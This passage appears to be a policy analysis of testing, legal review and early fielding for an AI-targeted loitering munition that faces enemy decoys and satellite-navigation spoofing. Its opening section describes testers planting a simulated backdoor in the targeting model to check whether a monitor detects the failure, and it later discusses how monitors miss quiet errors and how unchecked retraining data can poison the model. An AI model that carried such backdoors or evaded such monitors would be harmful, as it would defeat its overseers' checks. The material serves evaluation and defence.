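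Monitoring works best against errors with a clear warning sign, which a good decoy may not produce. If the decoy closely resembles the launchers in the training images and gets a steady, high score, it won't trigger the monitor. If a monitor that keeps the munition inside its search area uses the same satellite receiver as the navigation software, one spoofed signal will mislead both.

Testers therefore have to attack the monitor too. The AI guidebook tells them to verify that the monitor detects when the model is undependable and that the switch happens in time. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes a test that uses a simulated backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model, to make the model fail. Testers then check whether the monitor detects the failure.

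#### Assurance cases

The autonomy guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based process of this kind to help the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

The main claim in the munition's assurance case might be that the munition will rarely attack civilian lorries, even when the enemy uses decoys and spoofing. This would rest on narrower claims, for example that the model rejects lorries, that the munition stays in its area and that the monitor works when the satellite signal is false. Setting out the argument this way makes it easier for a reviewer to see gaps, such as testers having tried decoys and spoofing separately but never together. The case still depends on its assumptions about the enemy, and a tidy argument can make a weak assumption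 look stronger.

### Deception in survivability and lethality tests

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), or Manual 5000.99, lists deception among the ways a US system can avoid being attacked, alongside electronic attack and control of the signals it gives off. Here the system under test is deceiving the enemy, whereas an autonomous munition has to withstand deception by the enemy.

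The manual's approach to lethality is more useful for the munition. Testers fire at targets that represent the enemy systems the weapon must defeat, and count how many weapons they need for the desired effect. The manual also lets them use results from countermeasure tests. In the earlier example with 40 decoys, the loose threshold used 21 munitions to hit 9 launchers, or 2.3 per launcher, while the strict threshold used 1.3. On a range without decoys, both would use one munition per launcher.

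### A test matrix for the munition

Suppose testers want to know how the munition performs when several conditions change at once. They choose five factors:

- Terrain: open ground, woodland or town.
- Weather: clear, rain or snow.
- Sensor band: visible light, infrared or radar.
- Decoy: none, plywood, heated inflatable, or heated inflatable with radar reflectors.
- Navigation spoofing: none, a sudden jump in position or a slow drift.

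This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 324 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take 3,240 flights, which no programme is likely to afford.

Manual 5000.101 recommends combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between factors systematically. A common version does not test every full combination, but makes sure that every pair of settings occurs at least once. The munition must meet snow with radar, snow with plywood and plywood with radar, but not necessarily all three together. Twelve combinations are enough:

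| Run | Decoy | Terrain | Weather | Sensor band | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Open | Clear | Visible | None |
| 2 | None | Woodland | Rain | Infrared | Jump |
| 3 | None | Town | Snow | Radar | Drift |
| 4 | Plywood | Open | Rain | Radar | Jump |
| 5 | Plywood | Woodland | Snow | Visible | Drift |
| 6 | Plywood | Town | Clear | Infrared | None |
| 7 | Heated inflatable | Open | Snow | Infrared | None |
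| 8 | Heated inflatable | Woodland | Clear | Radar | Jump |
| 9 | Heated inflatable | Town | Rain | Visible | Drift |
| 10 | Heated, with reflectors | Open | Clear | Infrared | Drift |
| 11 | Heated, with reflectors | Woodland | Rain | Radar | None |
| 12 | Heated, with reflectors | Town | Snow | Visible | Jump |

Four decoy settings and three kinds of terrain make 12 pairs, so a plan that covers every pair must test at least 12 combinations. At ten flights per combination, the programme needs 120 flights.

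Using fewer runs leaves some combinations of settings untested. In infrared, heated decoys appear only on open ground, in runs 7 and 10. If the model mistakes them for real targets only in towns, where warm walls and engines surround them, this plan will miss the problem. The 12 runs include 120 of the 324 possible combinations of three settings (the full matrix also happens to have 324 runs). Covering all 324 combinations would take at least 36 runs.

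The plan is also more useful for finding failures than for explaining them. If the munition attacks a decoy in run 9, the cause could be the decoy, the rain, the town, the spoofing or some combination of these. To identify the cause, testers would have to repeat the run, changing one factor at a time. The AI guidebook warns that such plans, called covering arrays, may not capture the full range of a learned model's behaviour.

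A sensible programme would therefore simulate all 324 combinations, with many variations of each. It could fly the 12 to check the simulation against reality, then use its remaining flights where the computer search found the worst results. Testers can save munitions by running the weapon's software on a reusable aircraft. The autonomy guidebook describes starting with foam hobby aircraft, then moving to small drones and finally a modified fighter. Results from these stand-ins may not fully apply to the real weapon.

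Each flight should include a real launcher and civilian lorries as well as any decoys. For each one, testers would record:

- How many launchers the munition passed, and how many it attacked.
- How many decoys of each type it passed and attacked, with details such as their temperature.
- How many civilian vehicles it passed and attacked, as a separate figure.
- The model's score for every object, so that analysts can work out the results at other thresholds.
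- The gap between the munition's calculated position and its true position, measured by range equipment that does not rely on the spoofed signal.
- Whether the software detected the spoofing, and how long it took.
- Whether the munition tried to attack outside its area, and whether the monitor stopped it.

How much confidence a given number of flights can justify is a separate statistical problem, and it becomes harder when the enemy adapts.

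### What is public about real tests

Tests like these need equipment that imitates the enemy, which testers call threat surrogates. The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures supplies some of it. According to DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*, the centre carried out 32 test events in fiscal year 2024, which supported work on protecting aircraft, defeating drones and developing directed-energy weapons, among other things. None of the seven purposes the document lists is specifically to test whether an attacking weapon can tell a vehicle from a decoy.

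The centre has also worked on at least one autonomous system, an Army transport vehicle. DOT&E reports that the centre identified a way to imitate, in upcoming tests, enemy lasers that degrade the vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The vehicle does not choose targets, but the work shows that testers can prepare realistic attacks on an autonomous system's sensors.

Missile defence provides a public result on countermeasures, though not one about a machine-learning weapon. DOT&E says the US system can defend the homeland against a small number of ballistic missiles that use "simple countermeasures". That finding is weak evidence of how the system would perform against better ones. DOT&E also lists the need for realistic and emerging threats in tests among the programme's top five challenges.

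According to DOT&E, test ranges cannot fully reproduce the radars of major rivals or the jammers they use against satellite navigation and data links. Most ranges are also too small for the full flight of the AARGM-ER, a long-range US missile that attacks air-defence radars, FlightGlobal reported. In fiscal year 2025, only one of the missile's three tests against simulated air defences succeeded.

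Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* (2025) describes a June 2025 exercise at the Army's Yukon Training Area in which testers jammed and spoofed the satellite navigation of two prototype loitering munitions. Both reportedly failed quickly. This is a single trade report, so it is weak evidence about how the prototypes performed and even weaker evidence about other designs.

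The Pentagon's AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is supposed to help the test offices develop common tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. Its public toolkit for responsible AI links to software for checking data for bias. Such software might help testers discover, for example, that nearly all the decoys in a training set were photographed in summer. The AI guidebook describes the office's frameworks for planning tests.

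Tools do not make up for a shortage of people and facilities. Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025) that DOT&E had found testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that DOT&E's remaining staff had more work than they could handle after the 2025 cuts.

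The auditors have also criticised the policies themselves. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the Pentagon and the armed services should:

- Involve testers when officials plan how to acquire a weapon.
- Test in repeated rounds, with the help of digital twins, which are computer models kept in step with a real system.
- Get feedback from users throughout.

The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated rounds of testing would be especially useful against deception, because a single test near the end of development leaves little time to try a decoy, retrain the model and then try a better decoy.

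### Allied rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers AI across British defence, while the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 deals specifically with operational and live fire testing. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, lists the UK document's requirements on quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. Reliability is one of JSP 936's five ethical principles.

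The British approach makes testing part of a wider system for managing AI, which may help a team connect a technical failure to its legal and ethical consequences. The American manual gives testers more specific instructions about which data to withhold and which attacks to try. Outsiders cannot fully compare the two because the second part of the British rules, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a British research tool on military AI ethics.

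A working group's risk analysis in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* warns that adversarial attacks can undermine deep learning systems and that this is particularly dangerous in military use.

### What classification hides

None of these public sources gives the rate at which a fielded machine-learning weapon attacks decoys or civilian vehicles. They also do not describe the independent test set, decoys or spoofed signals that testers used for any such weapon. Manual 5000.101 also applies to the Pentagon's most secret programmes, but the public cannot check how closely any programme follows it.

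Secrecy about test decoys has the same justification as secrecy about senior reviews, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a weapon passed a hard test or an easy one. The Pentagon could publish some details at little risk, such as whether the weapon faced decoys its developer had never seen, whether a red team could change its tactics between flights, and whether testers counted attacks on civilian vehicles separately.

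## The case for legal review: Article 36 and national practice

Unlike Directive 3000.09, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a treaty duty, which a defence ministry cannot rewrite or waive. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that state. The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, which include equipment that contributes directly to attacks and the ways forces use their weapons.

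The words "some or all" cover two cases. If every use of a weapon would be unlawful, as with poison, the state must not use it at all. If only some uses would be unlawful, the state can buy the weapon but has to restrict how its forces use it.

Supporters of legal review argue that a state should never buy a weapon that cannot tell targets from civilians in the conditions where its forces will use it. Officials in a senior review can accept a risk because a weapon is valuable, but military value cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write that a finding of unlawfulness should overrule any advice in favour of using the weapon. Officials can still reject a weapon that the lawyers find lawful.

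A treaty duty also applies to states that have no policy like Directive 3000.09, including those that buy their munitions abroad. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, stresses that a buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's view of a weapon's legality or on another state's review.

### Who has to review weapons

Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, which cites work from as late as 2021, counted 174 parties to the Protocol. The 22 states that were not parties included the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey.

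The US policy of reviewing weapons is older than the Protocol, and Pentagon rules now require a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Israel, which like the United States is not a party to the Protocol, also reviews weapons and has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful ones. Lawand (2006) explains in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that every state has reason to check weapons before acquiring them because the law forbids every state to use unlawful ones.

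Article 36 would bind both countries if it were also customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally required. The US government says it is not customary law. Buchan finds the question difficult, partly because so few parties are known to carry out reviews. But Buchan argues that all states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war, and that they cannot do this without reviewing a weapon before they field it. This duty to review is narrower than Article 36 because it covers only the law of war and does not apply while a weapon is still under study. On this view, international law as well as US policy would require the US to conduct a legal review of the munition before fielding it.

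### What the lawyer asks

Under Lawand's guide, a reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the particular type of weapon. If none does, the reviewer applies the general rules of the law of war. This is how the questions might apply to the munition that hunts missile launchers:

| Legal question | What it means for the munition | Evidence the lawyer needs |
|---|---|---|
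| Is this type of weapon banned? | Does it carry a chemical warhead, for example? | A technical description |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Does the warhead injure people in ways that serve no military purpose? | Data on blast, fragments and wounds |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | Can its users direct it at launchers and limit its effects? | Separate rates of attack on launchers, decoys and civilian vehicles, with true and false satellite signals |
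| Distinction | Where and when does it reliably tell launchers from civilian lorries? | The same rates for each kind of terrain, weather and decoy |
| Proportionality | Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with the expected military advantage? | Blast radius, accuracy, the share of attacks that hit real launchers, and how many civilians are usually nearby |
| Precautions | Can commanders limit the search area and call off an attack? | Tests of the area limits under spoofing and of the radio link under jamming |

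The first two questions are much the same for an ordinary missile. A commander normally answers the last three, knowing what is near the target at the time of the attack. US reviews therefore focus on whether a weapon belongs to a banned category, is designed to cause unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. Lawyers then consider whether its use needs restrictions.

When the munition selects its own target, however, the commander must make these judgments before launch, without knowing which vehicle it will attack. The commander therefore depends on error rates that the review should have examined. Buchan writes that reviewers must pay close attention to whether a new weapon makes it harder to comply with these rules.

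Proportionality is especially difficult to assess because a model trained to label vehicles does not estimate how many people are standing next to them. The commander therefore has to judge the danger for the whole search area in advance. Decoys make the assessment harder still. In the earlier example with the loose threshold, only 43% of attacks hit real launchers, so a commander who knows that figure should arguably count the expected advantage of each attack as less than half of a launcher's value, while the danger to bystanders stays the same.

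A lawyer can often approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed uncrewed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The lawyer could give commanders a checklist based on those results. Lawand recommends writing such conditions into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement, where the people who launch it will see them.

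Lawand also asks reviewers to consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", which come from the Protocol's Martens clause. If the clause were a separate test, a weapon that chooses human targets by itself might fail it, however accurate the weapon was. Buchan finds that state practice does not support such a test and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

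### Lawful and unlawful deception

An enemy who fools the munition is usually acting within the law. Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an adversary without breaking the law of war or abusing the protection it gives. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A plywood launcher and a net over a real launcher are therefore both lawful. A false satellite signal resembles misinformation, so it should normally be lawful too. But an enemy who used one to deliberately steer a munition into a village would violate their own duties to civilians.

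The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading adversaries to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. Article 38 prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem, so painting the emblem on a launcher would be unlawful even if nobody died.

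A launcher disguised as an ordinary lorry is a harder case. Its crew commits perfidy if it kills soldiers who held their fire because they took the launcher for a civilian vehicle. If the crew only wants to avoid attack, the ban on killing by perfidy does not clearly apply, although the disguise may break other rules and endangers civilian lorries nearby.

Under Article 51, an enemy's violations, including unlawful deception, do not release an attacker from its obligations to civilians. If the enemy hides launchers among lorries, for example, the attacker still may not treat every lorry as a launcher.

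### Does "expected use" include enemy countermeasures?

Article 36 does not state which conditions a reviewer must consider. The usual answer, from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol (quoted by Lawand), is that a state need only assess a weapon in its "normal or expected use". It does not have to analyse "all possible misuses", because people can misuse almost any weapon.

On one reading, the review need not cover enemy countermeasures. "Use" means what the owner does with the weapon, and an enemy who sends a false signal is interfering with that use. Enough interference will send almost any guided weapon astray, so a lawyer who had to consider every trick could never finish a review. It also seems unfair to judge a weapon unlawful because of something the enemy did to it.

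The other reading starts from the word "misuses". The commentary's example of abuse is a precise weapon that its owner turns against civilians. An army that uses the munition against missile launchers while the enemy spoofs satellite signals is not misusing it, because it bought the munition for that job. Lawand writes that legality depends partly on how forces are expected to use a weapon "on the battlefield", and a battlefield includes an enemy who does not want the weapon to work. Under the guide, reviewers should also examine how reliable the targeting mechanism is and whether the weapon's foreseeable effects can be limited to the target. Goussac and Liivoja similarly say that reviewers must be able to foresee effects in the "normal or expected circumstances of use", and it is hard to see why those circumstances would exclude enemy interference.

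The guide mentions "counter-measures" once, in a list with doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. The term probably means measures taken by the weapon's owner, so the mention does little to settle the matter.

A recent article by Buchan supports the broader reading without quite arguing for it. Buchan lists adversarial attacks among the main difficulties in reviewing AI systems, and gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. In Buchan's view, technical experts have to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to impose strict conditions or find that forces cannot use the system lawfully. But Buchan also repeats the "normal or expected use" limit and does not discuss how it fits with the concern about adversarial attacks.

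The broader reading is more convincing, at least for lawful deception that a state can foresee. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, and the treaty names both as lawful, so its members should expect them. It would be strange if lawyers could approve a munition on the assumption that no enemy would use either.

This reading does need a limit, and Directive 3000.09's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" would be a sensible one for lawyers to borrow.

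### The munition with a false position

Suppose an army plans to use the munition over a military training ground with no civilian traffic. In tests with a genuine satellite signal, it stays inside that area. Its model mistakes 1% of ordinary lorries for launchers, which matters little in an area that has none.

The enemy then sends a false signal that drifts slowly, and the munition searches a motorway six kilometres away instead. If it flies past 200 lorries there, the chance that it accepts at least one as a target is

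1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

This assumes the errors are independent. On a side road with 10 lorries, the chance would be about 10%. The model is as accurate as it was in the tests, but the false signal has sent the weapon to a place where its errors kill civilians.

A lawyer who leaves out countermeasures would approve the munition based on its results with a true signal. If the review covers them, the lawyer would ask whether the enemy can spoof the receiver and where the munition would then go. The Protocol prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and a spoofed munition above a motorway comes close to that description. However, the munition is not unlawful in every circumstance, because it works with a true signal, and a false one may endanger nobody over an empty desert.

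The right result is therefore probably approval with conditions, such as these:

- Commanders may not launch the munition if there is civilian traffic within a set distance of the search area. That distance should be larger than the biggest position error in spoofing trials, since an enemy may do better than the testers did.
- The munition must compare its satellite position with images of the terrain below, and call off the attack if they disagree.
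- Where neither measure is possible, an operator must confirm each target.

The review should stop the purchase if the army cannot meet any of these conditions and wants the munition for a front line that runs through towns.

A reviewer could miss the problem by treating the satellite receiver as a separate item. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) notes that new navigation equipment may not need a review under Article 36. But British lawyers also consider whether new equipment changes the performance of a related system enough to require a new review of that system. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor that forms a critical part of it. The same reasoning should apply to the munition's receiver, which determines which vehicles the munition will find.

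One mistaken strike on a lorry would not automatically be a violation, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who then launched more munitions against the same false signal without new precautions would have a much weaker defence.

### How national procedures compare

Lawyers can only question spoofing results that they have been given. In the UK, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence think tank review weapons at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the weapon enters service. They require all relevant documents as soon as available, including the results of trials, live firing and computer modelling. They list this evidence in footnotes to their advice, and two lawyers sign each review. If forces need a weapon urgently, the lawyers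 can give their advice orally and follow it with a fuller written version.

Australia spreads its reviews over a weapon's whole life. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Damian Copeland describes three stages for autonomous weapons. Lawyers first explain the legal requirements to designers, then determine whether the finished weapon is lawful, and finally monitor whether it stays lawful in use. At the first stage, a lawyer could ask for a spoofing trial before the test plan is final.

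The procedures differ more on software updates. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which targeting software stopped recognising an enemy's tanks after the enemy put tyres on them. Engineers may need to update such software within hours, so it matters whether each update requires a new legal review.

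In the earlier retraining example, engineers taught the munition's model to reject heated decoys, but the share of ordinary lorries it mistook for launchers rose from 1% to 3%. On the side road with 10 lorries, the chance that it would mistake at least one for a launcher would rise from about 10% to 26%. The table applies four standards to that update.

| Source of the standard | When a new legal review is due | The retrained munition |
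|---|---|---|
| UK | After any change in use or capability | Needs one, because it can now reject heated decoys |
| US Army | When soldiers modify a weapon so that its intended use or expected effects change substantially | Probably needs one, if somebody measures the new error rate for lorries |
| Australia | Review continues while an autonomous weapon is in service | Falls within the continuing review |
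| Buchan | After a material change, but not continuously | Probably needs one, because attacks on civilian vehicles are a material matter |

The British standard is the easiest to apply but could require a review for every update. The other standards require finding out what an update changed before deciding whether it needs a review. A team that tests the retrained model only on decoys will see an improvement and may never request a legal review. The fixed tests suggested earlier for senior review would solve this if any failure also triggered a new legal review.

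McKee and Colclough suggest that headquarters could review the basic weapon once and let lawyers closer to the fighting review later changes. This would save time, but those lawyers would need access to test results and to people who can explain them.

Australia's broader rules for military AI still have a gap on software updates. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, a March 2026 defence AI policy commits the country to Article 36 reviews at acquisition. The article calls for a published rule on when an update to software that recommends targets requires another review.

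The UK and Australia have published how they review weapons, but neither routinely publishes the results. The UK Ministry of Defence says that reviews involve classified performance data, so national security will always limit openness. The public therefore cannot check whether British or Australian lawyers have asked what a particular weapon does when an enemy spoofs it.

### How many states review weapons

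An argument that relies on a legal duty binding every party is much weaker if most parties ignore the duty. By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had review procedures. A 2017 compendium from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also described procedures in nine states, though not all the same ones. In July 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* put the number at fewer than 20, and Buchan still used that figure in 2026.

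Jevglevskaja found at least 20 states that had a review process or had officially said they had one. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The other 18 make up about a tenth of its 174 parties. Some, including Russia, are on the list largely because their governments have said that they comply. Russia's statement does not show whether a lawyer ever examined the V2U.

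More states may review weapons without announcing it, and others may rely on reviews by their suppliers' governments. Relying on a supplier's review is particularly risky when the enemy uses deception, because the supplier may have tested the weapon against a different enemy's decoys.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that lawyers depend on data from people who want the weapon to succeed. Goussac and Liivoja note that manufacturers may hold much of the performance data, and that contracts and trade secrets can stop them from sharing it. In the UK, the team buying a weapon checks whether the lawyer has understood the technology. This check will catch technical mistakes, but the team has little reason to point out a missing test, such as one on lorries under spoofing.

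Good data would not solve every problem. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a model distinguishes civilians from combatants in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement". A model that relies on track marks would be succeeding by luck in this sense.

Supporters of legal review can reply that lawyers are free to ask for results from an independent test set, rather than accept whatever the manufacturer offers, and to refuse approval for uses that the evidence does not cover. Wood and Hamilton would also place legal advisers inside defence firms to catch problems during design. This reply works only if the lawyers are senior enough to delay a purchase and know enough about machine learning to notice missing tests.

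The lack of outside checks is a more serious weakness. When governments negotiated the Protocol, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win enough support. SIPRI (2015) observed that national reviews have no international oversight or established standards. Two states could therefore review the same munition and disagree about whether spoofing counts as part of its expected use, and neither would have to explain its answer. *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Minor, 2016), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, welcomes better reviews but does not consider them enough. Campaigners who share that view want a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

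Defenders answer that governments will not show foreign inspectors which decoys fool their weapons, and that sharing methods is more realistic. Parties to the Protocol can already ask one another about their review procedures. Australia convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices at the last of these. Participation was voluntary, so a state that prefers not to review its weapons did not have to attend.

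The legal duty still has some force without an inspector. A party that fields the munition without a review has broken the treaty even if the munition never hits a lorry, and other governments can hold that against it. But they first have to learn that there was no review, and they may not find out until after a strike on civilians.

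## The case for fielding early and testing in use

Most of the checking in senior and legal reviews happens before a weapon enters service. Supporters of early fielding object that the results go out of date. If testing takes six months and the enemy changes its decoys every month, a munition that passes is ready for decoys the enemy no longer uses. They would rather give the weapon to a few units sooner, record how it performs and keep correcting it.

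Supporters of early fielding also argue that delay does harm. While testers work, the launchers that the munition could have destroyed keep firing, and people have to attack them by more dangerous means. CSIS points to the loss of a US F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026 and the rescue of its two crew members, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Delay can also lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons that forces use in the meantime are less accurate than the new one. Testers would have to compare the old and new weapons under deception to find out whether that is the case.

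### How fast a correction has to be

Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every 28 days. Each one fools the munition until engineers retrain its target recognition model and the correction reaches the units.

| How the army responds | Days until units have the correction | Share of the time the munition is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing and approval | 180 | 100% |
| Notices the decoy after 10 days, retrains in 4, skips tests | 14 | 50% |
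| The same, with 2 days of tests | 16 | 57% |
| Notices after 3 days, retrains in 4, tests for 2 | 9 | 32% |

The six-month process never catches up, which is the main argument for fielding early. But skipping the tests gains only 7 percentage points, while noticing the decoy a week sooner gains 25. An army in a hurry should therefore work first on noticing new decoys quickly.

According to Wood and Hamilton, Ukraine has shown that forces can adapt drones, software, electronic warfare and doctrine within days. The tests an American review requires can take longer than a supplier needs to develop the next version. A review that starts only when the weapon is ready also finds faults late, so engineers have to rework every later version built on the faulty one.

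CSIS credits much of Ukraine's success to software developed around the needs of frontline units. Delta, the country's battlefield management system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It gradually gained more applications, including friend-or-foe identification and live video with AI analysis. This is good evidence that user feedback makes software more useful, but weaker evidence that it reduces targeting errors, because a soldier notices when a map lacks a feature but may never learn that a drone struck the wrong lorry. Hlad (2026), in *Treat operational feedback as a strategic resource, new paper argues*, describes a paper that similarly treats software as something armed forces never finish developing.

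CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. But CSIS would run the experiments in training and exercises, and would analyse performance after each mission as autonomy expands. This is much more cautious than testing on a battlefield, but it gives up part of the advantage of testing in use. American troops would build the decoys and, like testers on a range, would have to guess what a real enemy would do.

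### From first flights to wide release

Testing in use could follow four stages for the munition that hunts missile launchers:

1. Units fly it in exercises without a warhead, against decoys that a red team changes between flights.
2. In combat, an operator selects every target. The software records what it would have attacked, and analysts compare its choices with the operator's.
3. A few munitions select their own targets, in areas without civilian traffic.
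4. More units receive the munition if results stay within limits that officials set in advance.

Under Directive 3000.09, staged release still requires senior review at the third stage, and also at the second if the munition already has an autonomous mode. Supporters would need an approval that covers all the stages, or a waiver for urgent military need.

Each flight has to leave a record, which should include the software version, the camera images and any decision by an operator, as well as the scores and positions that testers log on a range. The munition must transmit this data before impact, or a second drone must film the result. A weapon without a modem, like the recovered V2Us, could not transmit it.

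Engineers then retrain the model on the new pictures and run regression tests, which check that an update has not broken what worked before. The tests need a large, fixed collection of pictures of real launchers, old decoys and civilian vehicles. In the earlier example, retraining raised the share of ordinary lorries that the model mistook for launchers from 1% to 3%. If the collection includes only 100 lorries, the retrained model has about a 19% chance of making no more than one error, so testers could think nothing had changed. With 2,000 lorries, they should see about 60 errors instead of 20.

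If a faulty update still gets through, units have to roll back to the previous version. Manual 5000.101 already calls for that ability, but using it at the front takes some organisation. Stored munitions may carry several versions, and somebody has to identify and reach the affected ones before a crew launches them.

### What the records would miss

Suppose a unit makes 200 attacks. The radio link works in 120 of them, and video shows that 6 of these hit the wrong target. The enemy jams the link in the other 80, so no video comes back, and 20 of these hit the wrong target. The true error rate is 13%, but the rate calculated from the video is 5%. The gap could be this large in practice, because an enemy has good reason to use jamming and decoys in the same places.

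A wrong strike that nobody observes can also make the next version of the model worse. If a munition attacks a lorry because it wrongly labelled it a launcher, the record will contain a picture of a lorry with that label. Engineers who add the picture to the training data without checking it will teach the model to repeat the mistake. Launchers that the munition flew past will be missing from the records unless another source finds them.

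The enemy can also manipulate what engineers learn. It could paint a white stripe on all its decoys for a month and wait for the other side to retrain its model. If the new model classifies striped objects as decoys, the enemy can paint stripes on its real launchers.

Some countermeasures won't appear in early use. A state that expects a larger war later may hold back its best decoys and spoofing equipment during a small one, or hide them from foreign observers. Months of good results against one enemy would then be poor evidence of how a weapon would perform in the larger war.

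Armies can reduce the first two problems by sending a drone to inspect a random sample of strikes, including some in jammed areas, and by investigating reports from civilians. For countermeasures the enemy has never used, they can rely only on intelligence and red teams, as they do when testing before fielding.

### What NSPM-11 orders

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It replaces an earlier memorandum on AI. It also requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but sets no error rates.

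Two of its definitions are relevant to deception. Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which addresses realistic and practicable countermeasures, because a decoy that nobody planned for would be outside the intended conditions. But the definition doesn't specify what level of performance is enough. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A munition that sends back no record would have trouble meeting this definition, however well it recognised targets.

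The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that retrained the munition's model overnight would need government staff to approve the update before sending it to the front. Approval need not take long if the staff have regression tests ready.

Several of the tasks have deadlines:

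| Task | Due in 2026 | Possible effect on testing against deception |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Could change which weapons need senior review, and on what evidence |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | 3 September | Could give testers a place to try decoys and spoofing, if money is available |
| Joint strategy for managing AI risk | 3 October | Could protect training data and models from tampering |
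| Standard methods for testing national security AI | 3 October | Could make results from different programmes comparable |

The first deadline passed without a public update to the directive. Outsiders will find it harder to check the deadline for test methods, because agencies could meet it without publishing anything. They must submit the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before any publication, and some may be classified.

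*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties "lip service". The memorandum's promises on testing will also have little effect unless agencies have enough people to carry out the tests.

### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

A year before NSPM-11, the Pentagon shrank DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 27 May 2025, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, and that the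 changes would save more than $300 million a year.

Counts of the testing office's staff before the cut differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. Breaking Defense, reporting the auditors' later figures, gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A letter from members of the two armed services committees, released in August by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), says the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173.

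The lawmakers recall that Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including one over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. They argue the cut puts soldiers at risk and say the Pentagon has never produced an analysis to justify it. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* adds that contractors had long filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

GAO has since reported that staff took on programmes in areas they did not know well. It also found that the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. Staff told GAO's auditors that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach units.

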